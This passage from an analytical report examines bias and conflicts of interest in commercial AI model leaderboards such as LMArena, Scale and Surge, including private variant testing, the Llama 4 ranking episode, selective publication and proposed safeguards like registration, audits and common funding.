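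Most of the gain comes from the first few versions. Collecting four times as many votes for each version halves it.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers did have this opportunity. They combined records of about two million votes on 243 models, and between January and March 2025 they sampled comparisons from the live site to look for models under code names. They found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Arena's image ranking had another 16 Meta variants, for a total of 43. Private testing was common on the site. LMArena's *Two Year Celebration* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

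Singh and colleagues could not see how the private variants scored, so they can't say how much Meta or Google gained by choosing among them. Instead, they ran their own test by entering two copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between.

Arena objected that the two scores don't conflict because their margins of error overlap. This is correct. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, or a standard error of about 10, so a 17-point gap between identical models is not unusual. But the objection doesn't answer the complaint, which is that a developer allowed to keep the higher score can gain places in the ranking through chance alone. At this level of error, picking the higher-scoring of two identical entries raises the score by about six points on average.

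Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. That gap is more than twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer one version to the other.

### How much fresh votes can fix

The dispute over the size of the effect is partly about what counts as bias. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues drew the variants' scores at random around an average of 1200 and recorded the best. A summary in the paper gives the gain as about 100 points with ten variants, while the main text gives it as about 50 points with 20. By the rule above, these gains would require the variants' scores to have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points respectively. Both are well above the error in an Arena score, so most of the simulated gain must come from real differences between the variants.

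Arena makes this objection in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. It argues that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary, that helping a developer find its best version is part of a benchmark's job, and that only the part of the gain due to luck is an error. Arena estimated that part from real votes at about 11 points for the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, which implies a standard error of about 5 points. For Meta's 27 variants, the same standard error would give about 10 points.

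Arena adds that users keep voting after a model's release, and these fresh votes remove the error because nobody selected them. How quickly this happens depends on whether the old votes still count:

remaining excess = original excess × old votes / (old votes + fresh votes)

If a score based on 3,000 old votes is 11 points too high, 2,000 new votes would reduce the excess to about 7 points, and 9,000 would reduce it to about 3. If Arena discarded the old votes at release, the excess would disappear, but the new score would be less precise until enough people had voted. In early 2025, Arena announced scores once a model had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing. A model could therefore appear on the leaderboard on launch day, when the press and customers were paying most attention, with a score based entirely on selected votes.

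Fresh votes can't remove a lead that comes from real differences, and they shouldn't if the only question is which model Arena's users prefer. The lead may still be unfair if only some developers could choose among many variants. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models outranks a stronger one because its developer can pick from several privately tested variants while the other developer enters only one.

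It is less clear whether access was unequal. Singh and colleagues say that only a few developers knew they could test many variants. Arena replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many as the site could handle. LMSYS (2024) did publish a policy with a section on unreleased models. But Arena promised to "explicitly state" in a future version that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the old wording left this unclear.

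Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena, as the paper discloses. Arena pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. By the paper's count, Cohere had only four private variants on the main ranking, all part of the authors' experiments. Arena's figure includes image models, which could explain some of the difference.

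The dispute also predates Arena's paid evaluation service, so it provides little evidence about whether Arena treats paying customers better. It is evidence about how early access can help a developer.

### Luck at the top of any ranking

Leading scores tend to be too high even when nobody has tested private variants, because when many models have similar ability, the one that ranks first has usually had some luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, where two models tied for first place with 79.2%, the estimated excess was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

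Keeping the test set private doesn't prevent this error, which comes from the limited number of questions. So if a top model does slightly worse on a second test, that is weak evidence that the first evaluator favoured it.

Outsiders rarely know how many versions of a model a developer tried, so *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden versions it would take to make a published lead unconvincing. Versions of the same model tend to fail on the same questions, so testing 27 of them on a fixed benchmark offers fewer chances of a lucky score than testing 27 unrelated models. In the paper's examples, 27 related versions require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

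Yang and Chen applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models on automatic tests. By their simplest calculation, one first-placed model's lead would still be convincing with 13 to 17 hidden versions, but in most of their scenarios it would not be convincing with 27. Such cases were rare, because 391 of the 394 leads of one developer's model over the next model in the table were too small to pass an ordinary statistical test even without hidden versions. A buyer who ignores small gaps will therefore avoid most of the harm from hidden testing.

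### Votes as training data

Privately testing more variants also gives a developer more of the users' requests, because a developer that runs its own models for Arena sees every request they answer. When Singh and colleagues increased their variants from one to three, the share of requests they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data on Arena's site and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. Arena accused them of undercounting open models, which by its own figures made up 40.9%. But Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and adding these brings their total for open models to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users.

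To test whether training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on equal amounts of data, varying the share that came from Arena. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, and had an AI grader compare each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

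| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge did not improve, so the model had learned something specific to this kind of request. In addition, 7.3% of the requests sent in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

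Arena objected that ArenaHard has a fixed set of questions and no human votes, so the result doesn't show a gain on the live ranking. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models trained in many different ways, and it could be lower for models trained specifically on Arena's data. A small model with little training in conversation also has more room to improve than a leading one. The experiment makes it plausible that unequal access to data affects the live ranking, but the size of the effect is unknown.

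The last complaint in the paper is about the removal of models. Arena listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons. This affected 89% of fully open-source models, 87.8% of open-weight ones and 80% of proprietary ones. A retired model keeps a score based on the requests users made while it was active, but requests change over time. For example, the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and a retired model that was good at Russian would get no credit for that increase. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through also changed the order of the other three. Removals could distort a ranking without any commercial motive, and the removal rates differ by eight or nine percentage points, so it is hard to tell whether proprietary models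 benefited much.

### Llama 4

In early April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which took second place on Arena with 1417 points, as The Verge reported in *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Meta's announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his website (Willison, in *Llama 4*), credited this score to "an experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one people could download.

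Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a model customised "to optimize for human preference". By 12 April, the downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder cautions that neighbouring models often had very close scores, so a difference of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality.

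This is a proven distortion, because the same site later ranked the model that people could use. More votes on the experimental version would have made its score more accurate, but would not have measured how good the released model was. Meta also did not release the version that had done best, so the usual defence of private testing, that it helps a developer find its best version, does not apply.

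heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Arena's rules did not forbid customised versions at the time and that Meta denied training on the benchmarks. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving to start a company and criticised Meta's management in the same interview, but his account fits what Arena had already found.

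Arena was not yet selling evaluations, so Meta could not have bought its ranking. Meta used its early access to the site under loose rules, and Arena corrected the ranking within days of the complaints.

The rules have since changed. For a time, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* marked a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The current version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), marks the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until there are "enough" fresh votes, without giving a number. It also allows all developers to test several variants. A developer that offers a model on Arena before its public release must confirm in writing that the publicly released model is identical to the one on Arena, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

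These rules directly address what Meta did, but they still let developers choose among private variants, because Arena reports the variants' results only to the developer. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it gets a score. Based on Arena's estimate of the error at that stage, the best of ten equally good variants would score about 13 points too high.

### When the customer decides what to publish

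A developer can also pay an evaluator for a comparison and then decide whether to share it. In 2026, Microsoft commissioned Surge to compare its new model, MAI-Thinking-1, with two of Anthropic's. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the model's technical report, describes the study, which used 1,276 tasks in English. Experts wrote some of the requests, and others came from the logs of Copilot, Microsoft's consumer assistant. Surge's raters had general or professional backgrounds and had passed several stages of screening. They first marked each answer for problems with five qualities, using a search engine to check facts, and then gave a preference on a seven-point Likert scale from −1.5 to 1.5.

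| MAI-Thinking-1 against | Won | Tied | Lost | Average preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 6% | 45% | 0.07 ± 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 5% | 52% | −0.07 ± 0.06 |

If a tie counts as half a win, Microsoft's model won 52% of its comparisons with Sonnet, which would be a lead of about 14 Elo points. Each step on the preference scale is 0.5, so an average of 0.07 is about a seventh of a step.

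MAI-Thinking-1's win over Sonnet is statistically borderline. It won about 51 more comparisons than it lost, and two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large roughly 14% of the time. The average preference, which also reflects how strongly raters felt, is just far enough above zero to be statistically significant if ±0.06 is a 95% margin, which fits the number of tasks. MAI-Thinking-1 did better on conciseness and tone, but the differences in accuracy, completeness and following instructions were within the margin of error.

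The companies' descriptions of this result varied. Microsoft AI's launch post, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, says that users preferred the model to Sonnet 4.6. Another Microsoft page says that users rated the two "at parity", which is closer to the numbers. Surge's own account mentions only the win over Sonnet and leaves out the loss to Opus 4.6, which was larger in terms of wins and losses. It adds that when leading laboratories want to show how their models compare with the best, they use Surge's evaluations "to prove it".

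Microsoft published that loss, the unfavourable half of the study, in its technical report. There is no sign that the raters were biased. The Copilot requests may have suited a model that Microsoft built for similar users, and Microsoft AI calls the agreement between raters strong without giving a figure. Neither is unusual for a company's own report.

More generally, even a fair study can mislead if readers see only the wins. Suppose a developer's model is exactly as good as 20 rivals, and the developer commissions a separate study against each one. Each study has about a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant win by luck, so the chance of at least one such win is about 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰). If the developer publishes only a winning study, the conclusion that its model is better will be wrong even though every number in the study is correct.

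With Microsoft's margin of error, lucky wins of this kind would average about 0.07, the same as the preference for MAI-Thinking-1 over Sonnet. A real difference could easily be that small too, and nothing suggests that Microsoft ran other comparisons and hid them. But a reader can't rule out luck without knowing how many comparisons the company ordered and when it decided which to publish.

An evaluator has reasons to let customers keep bad results private. Customers are more likely to order a study on those terms, and the evaluator gets publicity from the good results. Surge's public leaderboards are less open to this problem because a developer can't withdraw its model after a poor result, but Surge still chooses which tests and models to publish.

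### Looking for favouritism in the results

Results that embarrass the company publishing them are some of the best evidence against bias. In OpenAI's first GDPval results, for example, a Claude model ranked ahead of all of OpenAI's own. If OpenAI designed the test to favor its own models, the design didn't work, and OpenAI could have kept the results private. Microsoft's published loss to Opus 4.6 is a smaller example.

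This evidence applies only to that round. A company may publish an unfavourable result when it is introducing a test and wants people to trust it, then become more selective later. The missing GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra could be an example, or leading models may have become too good for the test.

A customer's high place in a ranking is weak evidence of bias. Surge has sold data to several leading developers, so one of its customers was likely to come first on Hemingway-bench even without bias. Bias would be easier to detect if only some strong developers bought from the evaluator, or if a developer's position changed after it became a customer.

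Scale comes closest to offering such a test, because it has kept ranking Meta's models since Meta bought a stake in the company. The two leaderboards on which experts rated answers directly can't show a change, because Scale retired both before the deal. On the newer leaderboards, Meta leads DistressBench, but its rivals lead the visual reasoning test and SWE Atlas. These results would be surprising if Scale favoured Meta on every leaderboard, but they are consistent with bias on a single one.

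Even a clear rise in Meta's rankings after the deal would not prove bias, because Meta also replaced its Llama models with Muse. A better check would be to compare Muse's rankings on Scale's tests with its rankings on similar tests by evaluators that Meta doesn't partly own. If Muse came first on Scale's test of emotional support but tenth on several similar tests, Scale would need to explain the difference. For now, Meta's success on DistressBench and its stake in Scale together create an appearance of bias.

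*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses OpenAI's score on FrontierMath alongside Llama 4 as an example of poor transparency, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) treats both as cases of gaming. But the evidence in the two cases is very different. The released Llama 4 model ranked far below the one Meta had advertised, whereas OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath and its access to most of the answers don't show that o3's score was too high.

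If o3 did much worse on the 50 problems that Epoch withheld from OpenAI than on equally hard problems that OpenAI had seen, training on the answers would be a likely explanation. This comparison would detect only a large effect, because the score of a model that solves a quarter of 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

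## What safeguards have been tried or proposed, and do they work?

Different safeguards prevent different biases. Meta could still have entered a special version of Llama 4 even if Arena had listed every investor and customer. A rule requiring developers to release exactly the model they tested would not stop raters from favouring a model whose training answers they had written. Nobody seems to have tested experimentally how well such rules protect language model rankings. But researchers in medicine, credit rating and environmental auditing, where similar conflicts have existed for decades, have measured what happens when testers are paid by the companies they test.

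### Disclosure

Disclosure allows readers to discount a result. METR's test for what needs disclosing, quoted in Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. Meta's 49% stake in Scale clearly needs disclosing by that standard. The notice belongs beside the scores, because someone who finds one of Scale's rankings through a search engine won't have read the 2025 press release about the stake.

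But readers who are told about a conflict of interest don't know how much to discount, and the warning can even make things worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to estimate the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more for accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more for high estimates suggested about $20, or about $24 if they knew that the student they were advising had been told about this incentive. Students who had been told guessed about $18 and those who hadn't guessed about $17, so the warning did not protect them.

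Leaderboard readers have the same difficulty, because they can't work out from a 49% stake how many points to subtract from a score. Disclosure is more useful when it includes information they can use to adjust scores, such as the number of versions a developer tested privately, or separate results for raters who have worked on that developer's training data.

An evaluator can also disclose only what its contracts allow. OpenAI's contract kept Epoch from naming its sponsor until around the launch of o3. The terms were better for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could say whether it had done so and whether the removals mattered. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not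 discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what that evidence showed.

### Keeping sales apart from scoring

A company that both sells to developers and ranks their models can keep its sales staff out of decisions about tests, raters and publication. It can also bar people from rating a model they helped to train. Enforcing the second rule requires only a record of who worked on which project, which a human-data company should already have for paying its workers. This rule could matter a good deal, since the choice of judge changed a model's rating by 44 Elo points in Bansal and Maini's simulation.

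Separating analysts from sales staff does less to reduce a firm's overall interest in keeping its customers, because those customers still pay the firm. In credit rating, the company that issues a bond usually pays the agency that grades it. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares ratings from two agencies before and after both charged issuers. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. During those years, Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After it started charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds that promised high fees or had weaker credit, where the agency or the issuer had the most to gain.

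The comparison with model rankings is imperfect. A rating agency can please all its customers by raising all their grades, but an evaluator that moves one large customer up a ranking pushes others down, and those customers have the money and expertise to complain. This gives some protection to developers who buy from the evaluator, but none to a university or small company that doesn't. An evaluator can also please several customers by publishing more leaderboards, so that more of them rank first on at least one.

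### Registering tests and publishing every result

Medicine has the best evidence on how sponsorship affects results. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 27% more often and reached favourable conclusions 34% more often. These increases are relative, so if half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

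The sponsored studies did no worse than the rest on the usual checks of method, and did better on blinding, so something those checks don't measure must explain the difference. Sponsors can choose a weak rival drug, a convenient dose or a favorable outcome measure, or leave a study unpublished. Some of the difference may also have an innocent explanation, if companies mostly pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising. Similarly, in model rankings, blind raters and two layers of review are no evidence that the company chose the requests, opponents and statistics fairly.

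Registration requires researchers to file a trial's main outcome and method of analysis in a public register before it starts, to keep them from choosing these after seeing the data. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials with US government funding. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration was not yet required, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Registration may not account for the whole drop, because ordinary treatment had also improved by then, which makes a new drug's benefit harder to show.

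Registration also exposes studies that are never published. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the medical literature with the files of the US drug regulator, which had a record of all 74 trials. The regulator considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials appeared positive.

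Surge's comparison of Microsoft's model with two of Anthropic's would have been easy to register. Before the raters started, Surge could have filed the names of the models, the number of tasks, the treatment of ties, the main measure and a date for publishing the result, whatever it was. A reader who wondered whether Microsoft had ordered other comparisons could then have looked for entries without results. Registration works less well for AI-graded tests, because a developer can run a comparison in an afternoon, look at the outcome and register it the next day as if it had not yet been run. The evaluator should therefore file the entry, and registration is most useful for studies with human raters, which are too expensive to run privately first.

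For Arena, *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended barring developers from withdrawing a score after submitting a model and setting a public limit on private variants. Developers can reasonably object to publishing scores for products they haven't announced, but publishing only the number of variants would avoid this problem and still be useful. A reader who knew that a model was the best of 27 variants could subtract about ten points from its launch score, based on Arena's own estimate of the error.

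### Secret questions and outside checks

A private test set protects against training on the test, which is a real problem. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite GPT-4, which solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest and none of ten recent ones. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding questions that are faulty or happen to suit a customer. OpenAI could discover how many SWE-bench Verified tests were broken only because it could read them.

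Truong and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep a benchmark's content private but publish its design, meaning what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They base this on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose publisher keeps current questions secret but publishes the specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. They place Stanford's HELM, which publishes nearly everything, at one extreme and Scale's SEAL at the other.

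Their division keeps the scoring rule secret along with the questions. They support this with a theoretical argument from work by three economists. Suppose a developer has ten weeks to improve a model and knows that either accuracy or tone will count for 80% of the score, but not which. If each week adds one point before weighting, ten weeks on accuracy will earn either eight points or two, while five weeks on each will earn five for certain. A cautious developer will improve both. But a secret scoring rule would be a mistake for a commercial ranking, because a company could reorder the models by quietly changing how it counts slight preferences, without altering any ratings. Publishing two sets of weights and choosing between them in a public draw would create the same uncertainty for developers without requiring anyone to trust the evaluator.

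Evaluators can also release questions in stages. If a company has 1,000 questions and replaces 250 after each round, it can publish the retired ones so that outsiders can check whether they were fair. The main burden is writing 250 new ones. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, withholds some tasks from everybody and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on the rest. FrontierMath's 50 withheld problems would allow the same comparison, but the hidden group should be larger. Even with 400 shared tasks and 100 hidden ones, scores of 80% on the shared tasks and 70% on the hidden ones would barely differ enough to rule out chance.

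Another technique lets an evaluator prove, without revealing a test, that it has not changed. A hash function turns a file into a short code, and changing even one comma produces a different code. If an evaluator published the code for its test set before a round of testing, an auditor who saw the file a year later could confirm that nobody had replaced questions after learning who was winning. The code would not show whether the questions were fair or whether a developer had a copy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* argues that current methods are particularly bad at protecting evaluators' secrets from model owners.

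*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist, based on 25 earlier works, for reporting how a test was run. It covers who the auditor is, the scope, the method, the access the auditor had, the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result. The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?* similarly recommends openness by default, with exceptions where details could enable misuse or spoil the test. An evaluator could follow either proposal without publishing test questions that are still in use.

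None of this replaces an outside auditor who reads the questions. If one question in twenty is faulty, an auditor who reads a random 100 out of 1,000 will almost certainly find an example. Favouritism is harder to find, because each question can be fair while the set contains too many of the tasks that one customer has practised. To check a human-data company for this, the auditor would need its sales records to compare the test with the data it has sold to each developer. Scale said in 2024 that it planned to bring in outside reviewers, and Truong and colleagues still describe the review as planned.

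An auditor whom the evaluator chooses and pays has the same conflict of interest that the audit was meant to solve. AVERI, a new institute for auditing AI companies, relies on donations and has raised $7.5 million, according to The Decoder, including some from employees of leading AI companies. The US standards agency NIST avoids most of this problem in its tests of face-recognition software. It is a government body, any vendor may enter, the test images stay secret, and NIST publishes detailed reports on the errors. But face matches can be marked right or wrong, so NIST has never had to find impartial people to judge quality, as an evaluator of stories must.

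### Named raters

Most companies don't say who their raters are. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues for naming them. The company uses only experts with public reputations, on the theory that people who have spent decades building a name are harder to pressure or buy. Naming raters also lets outsiders look up whether a rater has consulted for one of the developers, a benefit that doesn't depend on the rater's character.

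Naming expert evaluators puts their reputations at risk only if people can see what each expert decided. A famous physician listed among forty names, with no ratings attached, can be as careless as anyone else. Naming experts also doesn't stop a company from picking the requests or hiding a bad result, and well-known experts may avoid verdicts that would annoy a developer they hope to work with.

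Scientific journals have tested whether naming reviewers improves their reviews. Van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of Open Peer Review on Quality of Reviews and on Reviewers' Recommendations*, took 125 papers submitted to a medical journal and randomly chose which reviewers would have to reveal their names to the authors. The named reviews were about as good as the anonymous ones, but 35% of reviewers in the named group declined to take part, compared with 23% in the anonymous group. Peer reviewers are mostly unpaid, so paid raters might mind being named less, but the trial gives no reason to expect that naming them would improve their judgments.

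For leaderboards that need tens of thousands of ratings, permanent pseudonyms would probably help more. The evaluator could publish each rating under a code such as "physician 14" and give the real names only to an auditor, who could check the raters' qualifications and past employers. Anyone could then calculate how closely the raters agreed and whether the result depended on two or three of them.

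### Payment from a common fund

Developers could also pay into a fund that chooses and pays the evaluators, so that no evaluator depends on any one developer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which at the time meant roughly $10 million to $50 million a year from each leading company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would have to rotate after a set period. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators.

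Both proposals concern safety, but the sums would easily pay for expert rankings. GDPval needed 1,980 comparisons, each taking over an hour, to score one model. If the experts earned $100 an hour, that would cost a little over $200,000, so the smallest contribution, $10 million, would pay to score almost 50 models.

The best evidence for such a fund comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law there required many plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this at 233 plants, picked at random from 473. They randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians repeated a random 20% of the measurements, and in the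 second year an auditor's pay depended on accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% did. Under the new system, in which the plants didn't pay them, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The plants also reduced their pollution.

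The experiment changed the choice of auditor, the source of payment, the checking and the incentive for accuracy together, so it can't show how much central payment would achieve alone. The repeated measurements may have been essential, and they would be the hardest part to copy in model rankings. A second technician testing the same chimney can expect a similar number, whereas two psychiatrists may in good faith score the same answer 2 and 4. Repeat checks would therefore work for precise criteria, such as whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, but would do little to keep raters honest about style.

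Factory auditors need the owner's permission to enter a plant, but anyone can buy access to a publicly released model, so a fund could pay for an entire leaderboard without any developer agreeing to take part. If companies can stop contributing whenever they like, though, the fund's managers will worry about offending them, just as evaluators do now. Koivula and Tlaie's proposal to start the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading developers, makes this problem more serious. Multi-year commitments or a legally required levy would reduce it.

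### AEF-1 and its critics

AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025, contains the most detailed rules on evaluators' independence so far. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI systems, founded and chairs the Forum, a network of twelve organisations. The Forum wrote AEF-1 for outside evaluations of AI systems, mostly safety evaluations, and not for commercial rankings.

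The standard requires that the developer under test have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose any potential conflict that bears on the evaluation, including relevant equity stakes such as a competitor's stake in the evaluator. A checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. SecureBio, a member that helped to write the standard, follows it by refusing any payment that depends on results, keeping control of its own analysis, and letting developers remove confidential business information but not unfavourable findings.

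In September 2026 the Forum published stricter conditions in an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Such evaluators should not be owned or governed by leading AI companies and should have no other significant business with them. Applied to the commercial rankings, the two sets of rules give different answers:

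| Ranking | AEF-1: no control by the developer under test | Letter: no ownership, no other significant business |
|---|---|---|
| Scale, ranking Meta's models | Doubtful, since Meta has no votes but its AI chief chairs the board | Fails |
| Scale, ranking other developers' models | Passes | Fails, because of Meta's stake |
| Arena | Passes | Fails if its paid analyses count as other business |
| Surge AI and Mercor | Pass, unless one customer dominates | Fail |
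| Artificial Analysis | Passes | Unclear, since it doesn't publish its sales to developers |

A pass in the middle column also requires disclosure, and FrontierMath would have failed on that requirement alone when it first appeared. Micah Hill-Smith, co-founder and chief executive of Artificial Analysis, signed the September letter in a personal capacity, as did the head of Vals AI, another testing company.

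Bak-Coleman's first post, from November 2026, argues that the Forum's members are not independent, because billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 3 December 2026) criticises AEF-1 for asking only about simultaneous employment, which misses someone who left the developer last month or is waiting for an offer. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was talking to Anthropic about a job, and METR could still correctly answer "No" to the AEF-1 question.

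METR disclosed those talks itself, so the general rule on disclosure worked in that case even though the checklist missed them. The checklist matters more for an evaluator that wants to reveal as little as possible. A question about the past four years and pending offers would be easy to add.

Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 bars control by the developer under test but not by its rivals. OpenAI could control the evaluator of Anthropic's models as long as the evaluator disclosed OpenAI's stake. By contrast, American heart-disease guidelines count a tie to a maker of a competing drug as relevant, and experts with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote. This gap in AEF-1 matters more for rankings than for safety tests, because marking a rival down raises everyone else's rank. AEF-1 would therefore let Scale rank Google's and OpenAI's models even if Meta controlled Scale outright.

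The criticism about future access also applies to leaderboards. An evaluator who expects to need a developer's permission again next year has a reason to be lenient this year, and disclosure doesn't remove that reason. Artificial Analysis and Arena both benefit from receiving models before launch. A partial remedy would be to test only released models through an ordinary paid account, much as the American non-profit Consumer Reports buys the goods it tests in shops. The evaluator would publish its scores some days late but would not need anyone's goodwill. This approach would also have caught the difference between the two versions of Llama 4.

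Some people involved in the Forum responded to the first post by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, which led to the second post. Nobody seems to have replied publicly to the second post within two days. The September letter already addresses part of it. The letter's proposed ban on ownership covers all leading AI companies, including competitors, and it calls for funding that continues after an evaluator reaches unflattering conclusions. But the letter, which has more than 100 signatures, is a list of requests, while AEF-1 is the document that evaluators fill in.

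### What companies and governments have promised

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitment is voluntary and comes from an accord they signed with the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

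On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choices but objects that the agreements fall short of the September promise by OpenAI's chief executive to give evaluators the same access as employees. Goodfire also illustrates the gap that Bak-Coleman describes, because Anthropic invested in it in 2025. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls it.

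These auditors will examine the developers' safety practices. The reported commitments do not cover how Scale, Arena or Surge rank models, or require a developer to reveal how many versions it entered on a leaderboard. An auditor with access to a developer's internal records could easily count those versions if asked to.

Official work elsewhere is also mostly about safety. The European Commission has published a workshop report on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, but it covers only general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys American bills, executive actions and industry plans, which respond to concern about risks and harms. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is more relevant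 to commercial rankings, because it advises third-party evaluators in general and is meant to help businesses adopt AI with confidence. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, but ranking companies are not required to follow its guidance.

Official approval can also become outdated. Scale AI announced an agreement to test models for the US AI Safety Institute and called itself the institute's first independent evaluator. A few months later, Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale. Any accreditation scheme would therefore need to review evaluators again whenever their ownership changes.

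General consumer law applies to some paid rankings. In 2020 LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, agreed to pay $350,000 to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had called its rankings objective while selling places in them. A company that sold first place on a language-model leaderboard would risk similar charges. The case is much less useful against an evaluator that never sells a place but chooses tests on which its best customers' models do well.
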